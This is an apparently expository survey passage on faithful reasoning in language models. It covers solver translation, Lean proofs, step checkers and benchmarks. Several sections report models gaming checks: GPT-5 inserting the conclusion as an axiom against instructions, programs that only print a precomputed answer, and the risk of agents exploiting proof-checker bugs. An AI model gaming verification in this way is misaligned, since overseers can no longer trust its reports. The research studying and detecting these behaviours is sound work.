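| Searches in an order that favours the answer | Tries Ann, Bob, Cy first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Computes the answer independently | Tries every order under both conditions | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

An AI judge sorted the programs and matched reference labels in 57 of 60 cases. About 9% of the programs copied at least part of the chain's answer, and those that only printed it repeated every error. But when the chain's answer was right, all 26 printing programs that Amonkar and colleagues could check passed, so testing the output can't distinguish them from programs that solve the problem.

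The rate may be quite different in other settings, since 40 of the 47 printing programs came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, writing Python to plan visits. The programs labeled independent were also less independent than that label suggests, since 37 of the 84 whose chains had reached a wrong answer printed the same wrong answer. The model may have carried one misreading of the problem into both the chain and the code, or the judge may have missed a subtler way of copying the answer.

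### Do models distort a translation to reach a result?

A model could also choose premises to reach a particular result. Kim and colleagues looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each of 303 logic problems, each model had to write the premises as axioms and then prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checks that the proof follows from the axioms, but it accepts any axioms, including one that just states the conclusion.

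In some runs, Kim and colleagues asked the model to prove the conclusion true, and in others to prove it false. The model could report failure in either case. A faithful translation of consistent premises supports at most one of these proofs, so if both succeed, at least one translation is wrong.

Both proofs succeeded for only 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of those problems were faulty, for example because their premises contradicted each other, and excluding the faulty ones left between 0 and 4. Both proofs also succeeded for 3 to 11 of the other 100 problems, which came from Multi-LogiEval, and some of those cases did result from unfaithful translations. Usually, though, a model that couldn't complete the requested proof reported that it had failed.

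Kim and colleagues also tried hinting to the model that a literal translation might not be enough. Among the wrong proofs, 34.7% had an unfaithful translation with the hint and 16.0% without it, but these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases. The researchers concluded that there was no systematic distortion when a model wrote the translation and the proof together.

The result changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two calls. In the first call, the model wrote the translation. In the second, it was given the translation, told not to alter it, and asked to write the proof. GPT-5 added axioms during the second call in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it made errors in the first call that had the same effect.

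GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 mishandled the same problem in different ways. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs the fact that Tokyo hosted those games, which the premise doesn't state. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, although it then reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning already included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

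A program can find GPT-5's additions by comparing the output of the two calls. A system like LINC prevents them, because its prover receives the translation directly and can't add to it. Neither measure helps with DeepSeek-R1's version, in which the axioms stay the same throughout.

The finding that distortion is rare also depends on how well Kim and colleagues could detect it. They relied partly on an AI judge, which missed some cases. In one, the question was about a design by Max, but DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores.

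### Repairing code from error messages

In Logic-LM, repairs based on the solver's error messages raised the share of runnable translations from 66.7% to 84.3% with GPT-3.5 on FOLIO. With GPT-4 on the law school puzzles, the share rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, but accuracy among runnable translations fell slightly, from 60.0% to 58.8%. These figures imply that roughly half of the translations made runnable by repair still gave a wrong answer.

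A model can fix the problem described in an error message without restoring the intended meaning. For `Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9`, the error would be that y is undefined. Adding "there is a y" gives the claim that Subway has a rating above 9. Adding "for every y" gives the absurd claim that everything is a rating of Subway and exceeds 9. Deleting the formula also removes the error, but it loses a premise. All three versions run. Pan and colleagues saw accuracy on FOLIO level off over successive rounds of repair while the share of runnable translations kept rising.

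Repeated attempts may make distortion more likely. In the two-call experiment, GPT-5 averaged 2.06 attempts when it added an axiom and 1.31 on the same problems when it did not.

### Comparing several translations

LINC samples ten translations of each problem, discards those with syntax errors and takes the most common answer from the rest. This removes occasional errors but not those that most of the translations share, and a model that leaves out "Harry is a person" once will probably leave it out again.

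Comparing different methods may reveal more errors. On FOLIO, at least one of LINC and chain of thought was wrong on 74 problems, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those 21 were ambiguous or faulty. Disagreement between the two methods would therefore have been a useful warning. The chain of thought would serve only as a check in such a system, so it need not affect the answer.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test for mathematical problems that have exactly one answer. If Lean can prove the formal statement with two different answers inserted, the statement must misrepresent the problem. Two judges agreed that 187 of the flagged statements (83.1%) were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. After learning that Lean had proved the statements with two answers, they changed their labels for all 17. The test flagged 1.8% of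 problems when GPT-5.6 Sol had written the statements. It can't detect a statement that allows only a single, wrong answer.

### Translating back into ordinary language

Another check is to have a model translate the formal description back into ordinary sentences, ideally in a context without the original question, and then compare those sentences with the question. If "All birds fly" had been reversed in the formal description, the model would translate it back as "Everything that flies is a bird". If the description were a program that only prints an answer, the model would produce only a statement of that answer.

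This check can't detect when the translation leaves out an implicit premise. The formulas about Harry would translate back into the original sentences, which don't mention that Harry is a person either. Misleading variable names are also a problem, because the model may assume they are accurate.

Someone also has to compare the two versions. The formula about Max would probably translate back as "a design that Max adores", which is close enough to "a design by Max" for a careless judge to accept. Automatic methods can compare a formula with a correct reference, but there is no reference when the model invents its own symbols for a new problem.

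### Human review

People can check whether the premises match the question and whether the background facts are true, which no solver can do. But they need to know how to read the code, and they make mistakes. Lyu and colleagues re-examined the reasoning chains that their reviewers had rejected. On questions about dates, 41.7% of the rejections were wrong, mostly because the reviewers misunderstood a Python library or thought there was a better method. On questions about family relations, all the rejections were wrong, because the reviewers had objected to ambiguities in the questions themselves, such as whether a child's grandmother is one's mother or mother-in-law.

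Suitable reviewers can be hard to find. Lyu and colleagues could not select for knowledge of Datalog on their recruitment platform, so they chose people who knew Scala, a different programming language, to review the StrategyQA chains. These reviewers agreed with one another less than the reviewers for any other task did.

### Hiding the values from the model

The remedies so far check for errors after the model has written the translation. Amonkar and colleagues instead tried to stop models from solving the problem before translating it. Warnings in the prompt reduced this by only about a quarter. When the task was to plan visits to friends, the warnings almost eliminated GPT-OSS's programs that just printed a answer it had already found, but many of its programs still used a visiting order that the model had chosen in its reasoning chain.

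Restricting the context worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name, time and place in the problem with a placeholder such as `Person1` or `T1`, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The model could still describe the structure of the problem, but it had no values to calculate with. The amount of text devoted to solving fell by 97%, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, partly because it had to prepare the program for values it wasn't given.

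A program written this way can't print an answer that the model chose in advance, and the model's opinion about the answer has less opportunity to influence the program. The model can still write a constraint the wrong way round. The method also requires problems whose values can be cleanly separated from their structure. For example, the question "Would an apple sink in water?" would lose its meaning if `Object1` replaced the apple. Amonkar and colleagues used the method only for scheduling meetings and planning visits.

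### Designs that relax the solver

Some systems gain flexibility by giving a weaker guarantee. Arakelyan and colleagues designed FLARE for questions that are hard to express as strict rules, such as "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" The model writes a plan and then a program in Prolog, a language for facts and rules. Next, it writes an imitation of the record Prolog would produce while searching for an answer. It then answers with the question, plan, program and imitated record in its context.

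FLARE is more accurate than Faithful CoT on questions of this kind. On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 scored 65.5% with FLARE and 51.5% with Faithful CoT. But FLARE does not guarantee that the reasoning is faithful, because a language model produces the answer and can take it directly from the question.

FLARE instead measures how closely the model's imitation of a program run matches Prolog's real record. Arakelyan and colleagues make this comparison when the program runs, which it did in 67% of cases on average, and also check whether the imitation uses facts that the program doesn't contain. Models whose imitations were closer to the real records tended to be more accurate. A close match shows that the model simulated the program well, but not that its answer came from the simulation. Arakelyan and colleagues warn that the method could create "a false sense of rigour" when the underlying logic is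 flawed.

SymbCoT, which Xu, Fei and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses no external solver. A language model translates the problem into logical formulas, applies rules of inference to them step by step, and checks its own translation and steps. The formal notation makes an invalid step easier to spot, but here too, nothing guarantees that the answer follows from the formulas.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, keep the solver but let it work with imperfect translations. Their system, SSR, handles three kinds of fault:

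- **Malformed formulas.** SSR replaces a malformed formula with "true", which constrains nothing. If more than one formula is malformed, or the query itself is, SSR falls back on an ordinary chain of thought.
- **Contradictory facts.** SSR keeps the consistent set of facts with the greatest total weight. The weights can be equal, or they can depend on how certain the model was when it wrote each fact φ. In that case the weight is exp(−H(φ)), where H(φ) is the average entropy of the model's output for that fact. An entropy of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.90, and an entropy of 1.5 gives about 0.22.
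- **Missing facts.** If several answers remain possible, the solver searches for an additional premise that would leave only one. The language model then decides whether the problem or common knowledge supports that premise.

On ProofWriter, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.0% with SSR and 77.9% with Logic-LM. On FOLIO, GPT-4o did about equally well with both, at 75.2% and 76.1%.

SSR preserves part of the guarantee. Unless it falls back on a chain of thought, its answer follows from the facts it kept and the premises it added, and a reader with a record of both can check them. The choice of facts is less transparent. If SSR weights facts by the model's certainty, which isn't part of the written chain, two identical translations can lead to different answers. A confident misreading can also displace a correct fact that the model wrote with less certainty. When a premise is missing, the model's yes or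 no can settle the answer, so an opinion in the prompt could influence the result without appearing in any formula.

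## Can formal tools check or restrict each step?

When a solver handles the whole problem, the reader may get an answer but no steps, as when the planner worked out all eight of the household robot's actions. Some researchers instead keep the model's step-by-step chain and apply a tool to each step. The tool can rule out invalid steps while the model is writing or check the chain afterwards.

### Allowing only valid inferences

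*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) presents LogicGuide, a system that restricts a language model while it writes. LogicGuide connects the model to Peano, a theorem-proving program that can list every conclusion that follows in one step from what the model has already established.

The model first writes each assumption in the problem, and the goal it has to prove or disprove, as a formula. It then alternates between formal inferences in special brackets and English sentences that express them. The system doesn't restrict the English, but inside the brackets it blocks any token that would lead to a formula outside Peano's list.

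One problem has 18 assumptions, including "Sheep are bitter", "Every sheep is a vertebrate" and "Alex is a sheep". The goal is the statement that Alex is not bitter. The first inference works like this:

1. The model opens a bracket.
2. Peano applies the rules to the known facts. The only fact about Alex is that Alex is a sheep, and two rules apply to sheep, so the list contains "Alex is bitter" and "Alex is a vertebrate".
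3. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens as usual, and the system removes those that fit neither formula. Even if the model favours "Alex is not bitter", it can't write it here.
4. The model chooses "Alex is a vertebrate" and repeats it in English. Peano adds it to the known facts, so "Alex is a mammal" joins the list for the next inference.

GPT-3 then inferred that Alex is a feline, a snake and a cow, among other things, and reached "Alex is bitter" only at its 14th inference. This contradicted the goal, so GPT-3 answered "False". All 14 inferences were valid, but only the last was needed for the conclusion.

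With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly perfect on the artificial puzzles of PrOntoQA, and their accuracy on ProofWriter rose from about chance to 80%. The weaker LLaMA 13B did worse on ProofWriter with LogicGuide than without it, because it often translated the assumptions inconsistently, for example writing `sees` in one formula and `see` in another. Poesia and colleagues wrote 60 problems about what an assistant must, may or must not do with people's calendars. LogicGuide raised GPT-3's accuracy on these from 61.6% to 80.0%.

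Translation errors usually stopped a proof rather than leading to a wrong result. The models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions. When Peano had no more inferences available, the models declined to answer 78% of the time, although none of their worked examples showed this.

LogicGuide also made the models less likely to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion fitted common sense. For example, if some librarians are happy people and some happy people are healthy, it doesn't follow that some librarians are healthy, but the models tended to accept arguments like this without LogicGuide. With it, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged nearly all of the arguments correctly.

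### When the answer goes beyond the proof

The model still writes the final answer, and it can disregard the formal steps. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo formally inferred that Sam is a sheep, objected that Sam is a snake, and gave up, although the assumptions implied both. In another, LLaMA had mistranslated a rule, so Peano produced no inferences. LLaMA still answered that the lion does not chase the lion, which was wrong under the original rules.

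A model can also reach a correct answer without proving it, even when each formal inference is valid. In a third problem, the goal was to show that the cow does not need the cat. GPT-3.5 Turbo formally inferred that the squirrel does not need the cat, then wrote in English that the cow does not and that it had reached the goal.

Peano's record shows whether the model has proved or disproved the goal, so a developer can accept only answers that match this record, which Poesia and colleagues call certified answers. Under this rule the formal chain determines the answer, as it does with a solver. The model still sees the whole question when it chooses among the valid inferences, so a professor's note in the prompt can influence which ones it chooses. That influence can't reverse the answer, because consistent assumptions can't prove both the goal and its opposite. The note can still influence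 how the model translates the assumptions.

Certified answers also make better training data. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on its own solutions to PrOntoQA problems. Training on solutions written without LogicGuide did not meaningfully improve accuracy, even when their answers were correct, because a model can often guess the right answer to a true-or-false question. Training on all the correct LogicGuide solutions raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, and training on only the certified ones raised it to as much as 86%.

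LogicGuide does not check whether the problem supports the model's assumptions. A newer system, *CPUNeSy* (2026), allows a statement as a premise only if the source text supports it.

### Checking each step from its cited premises

A developer can also let the model write freely and check the chain later. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* without translating anything into logic. In their format, Natural Program, the model numbers the facts in the question and then writes its steps, each followed by the numbers of the statements it uses. In a separate call, the model is given one step and the statements it cites, and judges whether the step follows from them. Unlike Selection-Inference, which hides the other statements from the model that writes the inference, Natural Program hides them only from the checker.

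This isolation made the checker more accurate. Ling and colleagues tested ChatGPT on equal numbers of valid and faulty chains. When it checked whole chains, it labeled almost all of them valid and was right 52% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 57% when it checked single steps with all the premises available, and to 69% when it was given only the cited premises. Even then, it detected only 54% of the faulty chains.

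The model writes ten chains for each question. The system discards any chain with a step that fails, then picks the most common answer among the rest. Accuracy was slightly lower with this filter than without it, partly because some of the discarded chains had correct answers.

In one discarded chain, the problem stated that it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the statement about April, even though the 0.81 came from the statement about March. In this case, checking the logic also exposed an inaccurate citation.

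### Valid steps and faithful steps

The two kinds of fault usually don't coincide. In another of Ling and colleagues' examples, the question is how much more likely Jerry is to roll a number greater than 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, so the difference is 25 percentage points. GPT-3.5 wrote that only two of the six numbers are greater than 3, for a chance of 1/3, and that the chance of two even numbers is 1/12. It then subtracted and got the correct answer, 25%.

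Both probabilities are wrong, and the errors cancel out. The chain is invalid, but it is still faithful if the model did get its answer by subtracting 1/12 from 1/3.

The reverse happened in the television example. The model picked its answer from a pattern in the prompt, then wrote a correct multiplication for it. A checker that reads only the text would approve every step, because a model that really did the multiplication could write the same chain.

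Natural Program's filter affects which answers the system returns, but not how the model reaches them. With a perfect checker, every returned answer would follow from the cited premises, so the chain would be sufficient in Jia and colleagues' sense. The model could still have chosen the answer before it wrote the chain.

### Translating each step into logic

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's judgement of each step with a logical test. A language model translates each step into a formula, and the solver Z3 checks whether the formula follows from what the chain has already established. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, an accompanying document or common sense.

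In their main example, a document states that children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and the chain has four steps:

1. **Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.** Nothing is established yet, so the language model looks for support and finds it in the question.
2. **Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.** This needs a link between age and birth year. The language model supplies a common-sense premise, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), where x is a person and y is a year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, Z3 confirms the step.
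3. **A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.** The language model finds the document's rule, and the step follows because anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21.
4. **Therefore, Charlie qualifies.** This follows from the earlier steps.

VeriCoT labels a failed step "contradiction" if the established statements rule it out, "ungrounded" if it can't find enough support, and "untranslatable" if it can't produce a usable formula. Feng and colleagues write that if Charlie is known to be at most 18, the claim "Charlie is at most 15" would count as a contradiction. By their definitions it should be ungrounded, because someone who is at most 18 may or may not be at most 15.

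They tested VeriCoT on chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column of the table follows from their other figures.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers overall | Correct when the chain passed | Correct when the chain failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
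| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing the check was a strong sign of a correct answer on the artificial puzzles but a weak one on the biomedical questions. Most chains failed, including most of those with correct answers. On tax law, 13.2% of all chains both passed and had the correct answer.

Without the search for premises, only 3.3% of the ProofWriter chains passed. But VeriCoT looks for these premises after the model has written the step, so they show one way to justify the step, which may not be how the model reached it. A separate language model can judge whether the premises are acceptable, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that either the premises or the original chain is correct.

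When a chain fails, VeriCoT can send the errors back to the model and ask for a new chain. This made many more chains pass but changed accuracy little. On ProofWriter, the share of chains that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, the share that passed rose by 8 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about one.

Training on VeriCoT's verdicts had a similar effect. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chains that passed VeriCoT's checks, then trained it to prefer passing chains to failing ones. The second stage raised the model's pass rate on BioASQ from 22.9% to 26.8%, but accuracy went from 79.7% to 79.4%. In both experiments, the model may partly have learned to write better justifications for answers it would have given anyway.

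In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, Chen, Cao and Pan (2025) apply a similar check to a smaller model in their Step-Wise Reasoning and Verification framework (SWRV). Llama-3-8B writes a chain, and a parser splits it into statements, each paired with its evidence. Either a language model or Z3 then marks each pair as true or false. When Z3 is used, OpenAI's o3-mini first translates the question and the steps into formulas. If Z3 reports a syntax error, o3-mini tries again, up to three times.

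If the verifier can't reach a verdict, SWRV counts the step as correct, so a step marked "true" may be one the verifier couldn't check. Z3 succeeded about 72% of the time. The whole process had an F1 score of 0.078 out of 1 for judging steps, which suggests that it rarely both extracted a step correctly and judged it correctly.

One of SWRV's examples shows why it matters which premises a checker uses. In a puzzle about assigning seven recruits to branches of the army, the chain concludes that recruit F must be an engineer because F and G can't be in the same branch. That reason doesn't support the conclusion, but the question states that F is an engineer. A checker that uses only the stated reason should reject the step, while one that uses everything in the question should accept it despite the bad reason.

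VeriCoT and SWRV check a chain after the model has written both the chain and its answer, so they can only certify the chain. A developer could withhold answers whose chains fail, as Natural Program does, but the model could still take its answer from the prompt instead of the chain. Only LogicGuide, with the rule that its answers must be certified, takes the answer from the checked steps.

### Testing support and reliance together

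A checker would need information about the model's behaviour to tell whether the model used the premises that support a step. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) combines a behavioural test with a logical one. It translates the facts in the context and each step of the chain into simple logical statements, then uses counterfactual attribution to estimate which facts the model relied on when it wrote each step. Counterfactual attribution generally means changing or removing a fact and measuring how the model's output changes.

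NSF-CoT combines three scores for each step:

- **Groundedness** is how well the full context supports the step.
- **Validity** is how well the facts that the model relied on support the step.
- **Utility** is how much the step helps to reach the final answer.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys ways to judge reasoning chains and lists the same three criteria, plus coherence. NSF-CoT's validity is stricter than the usual logical validity because the support has to come from facts the model used.

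Suppose that in Charlie's case the model remembered the benefits rule from training and would have written step 3 even if the document hadn't mentioned it. VeriCoT would find the rule in the document and pass the step. NSF-CoT should score the step high for groundedness but low for validity, because the model did not rely on the supporting fact in the document.

NSF-CoT checks support with both a solver and a language model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Pramanik and colleagues report that it outperformed three other kinds of faithfulness test on the question sets OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA.

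NSF-CoT's estimate of reliance can still be wrong when either of two facts would support a step on its own, just as redundant steps can mislead Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test. NSF-CoT could also miss the influence of a professor's note if it doesn't include the note among the facts. Because it scores the chain after the model has written it, a low score can warn an overseer about a shortcut but can't block it.

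### Lean proofs as certificates

Proof assistants such as Lean apply the strictest checks of this kind. The most prominent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof the next day after confirming four things:

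- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had already vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two separate programs compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it.

Comparing statements matters because a correct proof can establish something other than what readers expect. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), when OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers, about 38 sets of code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that they did.

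Lean's reliability rests on its kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports not having seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. To reduce the risk, Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that con-leche comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided the set theory behind that proof is consistent.

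Con-leche accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it and took less than half an hour to check the full proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms and counted 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on.

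The verdict that the hypothesis is true therefore depends entirely on the checked steps. The code records these logical dependencies, but not how Claude and Alpöge found the proof, which ideas failed, or why a particular intermediate result seemed promising. People know about the discovery from Alpöge's own written account. According to the summary in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

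A much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks. The two texts are too different to both be records of the original search, but both prove the theorem. Mathematicians who only want to know whether the hypothesis is true don't need to know how the proof was found.

Understanding the proof is a further task. Rubinstein used Claude and other AI systems to write a guide in the style of ordinary mathematics, and by 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages. The Lean proof was already complete, but the draft still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

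## What do these constraints cost, and when are they worth it?

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is a case outside benchmarks where people rely on a deterministic tool's result. Conditions were unusually good because experts had already written the hypothesis in formal language. Most questions are asked in ordinary language, and what it takes to get a guarantee varies widely between them.

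Restricting context usually lowers accuracy. Factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy gain that chain of thought provides over direct answers, and Markovian training scored 3.6 points lower on average than the same training with the question still visible. Solvers seemed to be the exception, since Faithful CoT beat ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten datasets. But that study is from 2023, and language models have since become much better at reasoning in prose.

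### Logic problems with newer models

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. It used 600 problems from ProofWriter, 500 from PrOntoQA and 300 ordering puzzles. Each model either wrote a reasoning chain and an answer or translated the problem into formal statements for a solver. Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per problem and substituted a random guess when a translation didn't run, whereas earlier solver systems often repaired failed translations or took a vote among several.

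The solver's advantage almost disappeared. Averaged over the three sets, it ranged from −0.25 to +0.63 percentage points across the four models. All four scored 100% on PrOntoQA with both methods and did slightly worse with the solver on the ordering puzzles. The largest gain was 2.2 points, for Gemini on ProofWriter, where Logic-LM had given GPT-4 almost 12 points in 2023.

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show, so Wang and colleagues also generated harder problems.

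| Inferences needed | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

Four language models judged 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers and attributed 76% of them to faulty reasoning and 18% to invented facts. A solver avoids faulty inferences, but its accuracy also fell on longer problems, because the model translating them had more chances to give one property two different names. That breaks the proof, so the solver returns "uncertain". In the hardest group, the solver version was right on 98% of the problems whose answer was "uncertain", but only 58% of the true statements and 56% of the false ones.

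The size of the advantage is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues built each problem from a formal proof, which suits a solver, and they call the measured gains an upper bound. But they discarded problems on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which probably helped the chain of thought.

Smaller models gave mixed results. Qwen3-32B gained between 2 and 10 points from the solver on the three original sets, while Gemma 3 27B gained on one and lost 8 to 9 points on the other two. GPT-5-nano fell from 98.8% to 45.0% on ProofWriter, probably because few of its translations ran. Some small versions of DeepSeek-R1 attempted the problem in prose instead of translating it as instructed.

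### Search, arithmetic and background knowledge

In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o on a wider range of tasks. The model either wrote a chain of thought or translated the problem into Prolog or Python. The table gives the best result from the program versions.

| Task | Chain of thought | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems with a hidden input (GSM-Reversed) | 90.3% | 87.8% |
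| Word problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Easier logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| Harder logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| Science questions with supporting facts (EntailmentBank) | 81.8% | 27.4% |

In a logic-grid puzzle, the clues determine who lives in which house, what each person drinks and so on. Six houses and six features allow (6!)⁶ arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A solver tries a value, follows its consequences and goes back if they contradict a clue. According to He and Wang, GPT-4o tended to apply one rule after another in its prose chains, without this trial and error.

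A tool that checks single steps can help with the same kind of puzzle. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model makes one small claim at a time, such as that Alice owns the cat. A program rejects claims that contradict earlier ones and fills in whatever follows from those it accepts. One version solved 97% of 35 logic-grid puzzles, selected from 1,000, on which direct answers and ordinary reasoning chains scored 0%. After tests on algebra, Usmanova and colleagues concluded that the advantage is specific to problems with many interacting constraints.

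The science questions show the opposite case. In one, the search was trivial and the difficulty lay in what the words meant. GPT-4o had 25 facts and had to say which measurement is best expressed in light-years. In prose, it combined two of the facts and correctly answered the distance between stars. In Prolog, it turned all 25 sentences into formal statements, including "both means two", and then had to define "best expressed in light-years". Its rule accepted any measure of how far an object moves, so the program would answer "distance moved".

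The 54-point loss on these questions probably overstates the problem, because GPT-4o was given no worked example of this kind of program. On the logic-grid puzzles, adding a worked example raised the average score for Python from 38.1% to 71.7%.

### Letting the model choose the solver

In most of these experiments, the researchers picked the solver for each dataset. A system for general use would have to pick one itself. Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, built one that works in five steps:

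1. A language model splits the input into separate problems and labels each with one of four types of reasoning.
2. A router sends each problem to the solver for its type: Pyke, Prover9 or Z3, which Logic-LM also uses, or MiniZinc for ordering and assignment puzzles.
3. A language model translates the problem into that solver's language.
4. The solver runs.
5. A language model converts the output into a final answer.

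On a shuffled mixture of five datasets, the system scored 92.1% with GPT-4o. The best alternative without a solver scored 75.1%, answering directly from a prompt that already named the type of reasoning. GPT-4o chose the correct solver 98.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 99.3%, but DeepSeek's overall score was only 73.4% because its translations were worse. When Xu and colleagues assigned solvers at random, GPT-4o's score fell to 29.0%.

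FOLIO, whose problems use more natural language, is an exception to the average. The system scored 69.1% on it, compared with 76.0% for answering directly. But the system did better at matching patients to clinical trials, which also involves realistic text, scoring 82.3% compared with 78.0%. Some of the comparisons are also doubtful. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 7.8% when it answered PrOntoQA's true-or-false questions directly, which is far below chance, so the scoring probably failed to recognise many of its answers.

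Small models could often choose a solver but not translate problems into its input language. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.0% with the system. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations raised its score to 41.0%, still below the 48.7% it scored by answering directly.

Automatic choice also adds two places where the prompt can influence the result. These are the choice of solver, which at least leaves a record, and the last step, where a language model interprets the solver's output, as it sometimes does in Logic-LM.

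### Scheduling and planning with stronger models

Current reasoning models have caught up with solvers on logic problems of up to five steps, but scheduling involves far more search. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 300 scheduling problems. The models either wrote a schedule directly or wrote code for CP-SAT, Google's constraint solver. A separate program checked every schedule against the original data.

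A schedule is feasible if it breaks no rule. The gap is how much longer a feasible schedule takes than the best one known, and the table shows the median gap.

| Model | Feasible, direct | Feasible, solver code | Gap, direct | Gap, solver code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 12.0% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
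| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 395.8% | 2.6% |

Ten of the 13 models produced more feasible schedules with the solver. GPT-5.5 produced slightly fewer, but they were usually as short as the best known schedules. Only 5% of GPT-5.5's programs failed to run, so most of its failures came from code that ran but gave an invalid schedule or none.

The low direct scores may partly reflect the set-up. The problems come from *SCHEDBench* (2026), which used the models' default settings and left open whether longer reasoning would help. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) had six frontier models solve 200 optimisation problems without a solver, and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's job-shop schedules were feasible. That is far higher than the 4.7%, though the problems may have been easier. The best model tested, GPT-5.2-pro, still gave feasible answers to only 65.0% of all the problems and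 optimal answers to 30.5%.

In planning, one model no longer gains accuracy from using a traditional planner. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares models and traditional planners on 360 tasks already written in a formal planning language. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, and the best planner solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per task. Any valid plan counted as a solution, but planners still have a clear advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

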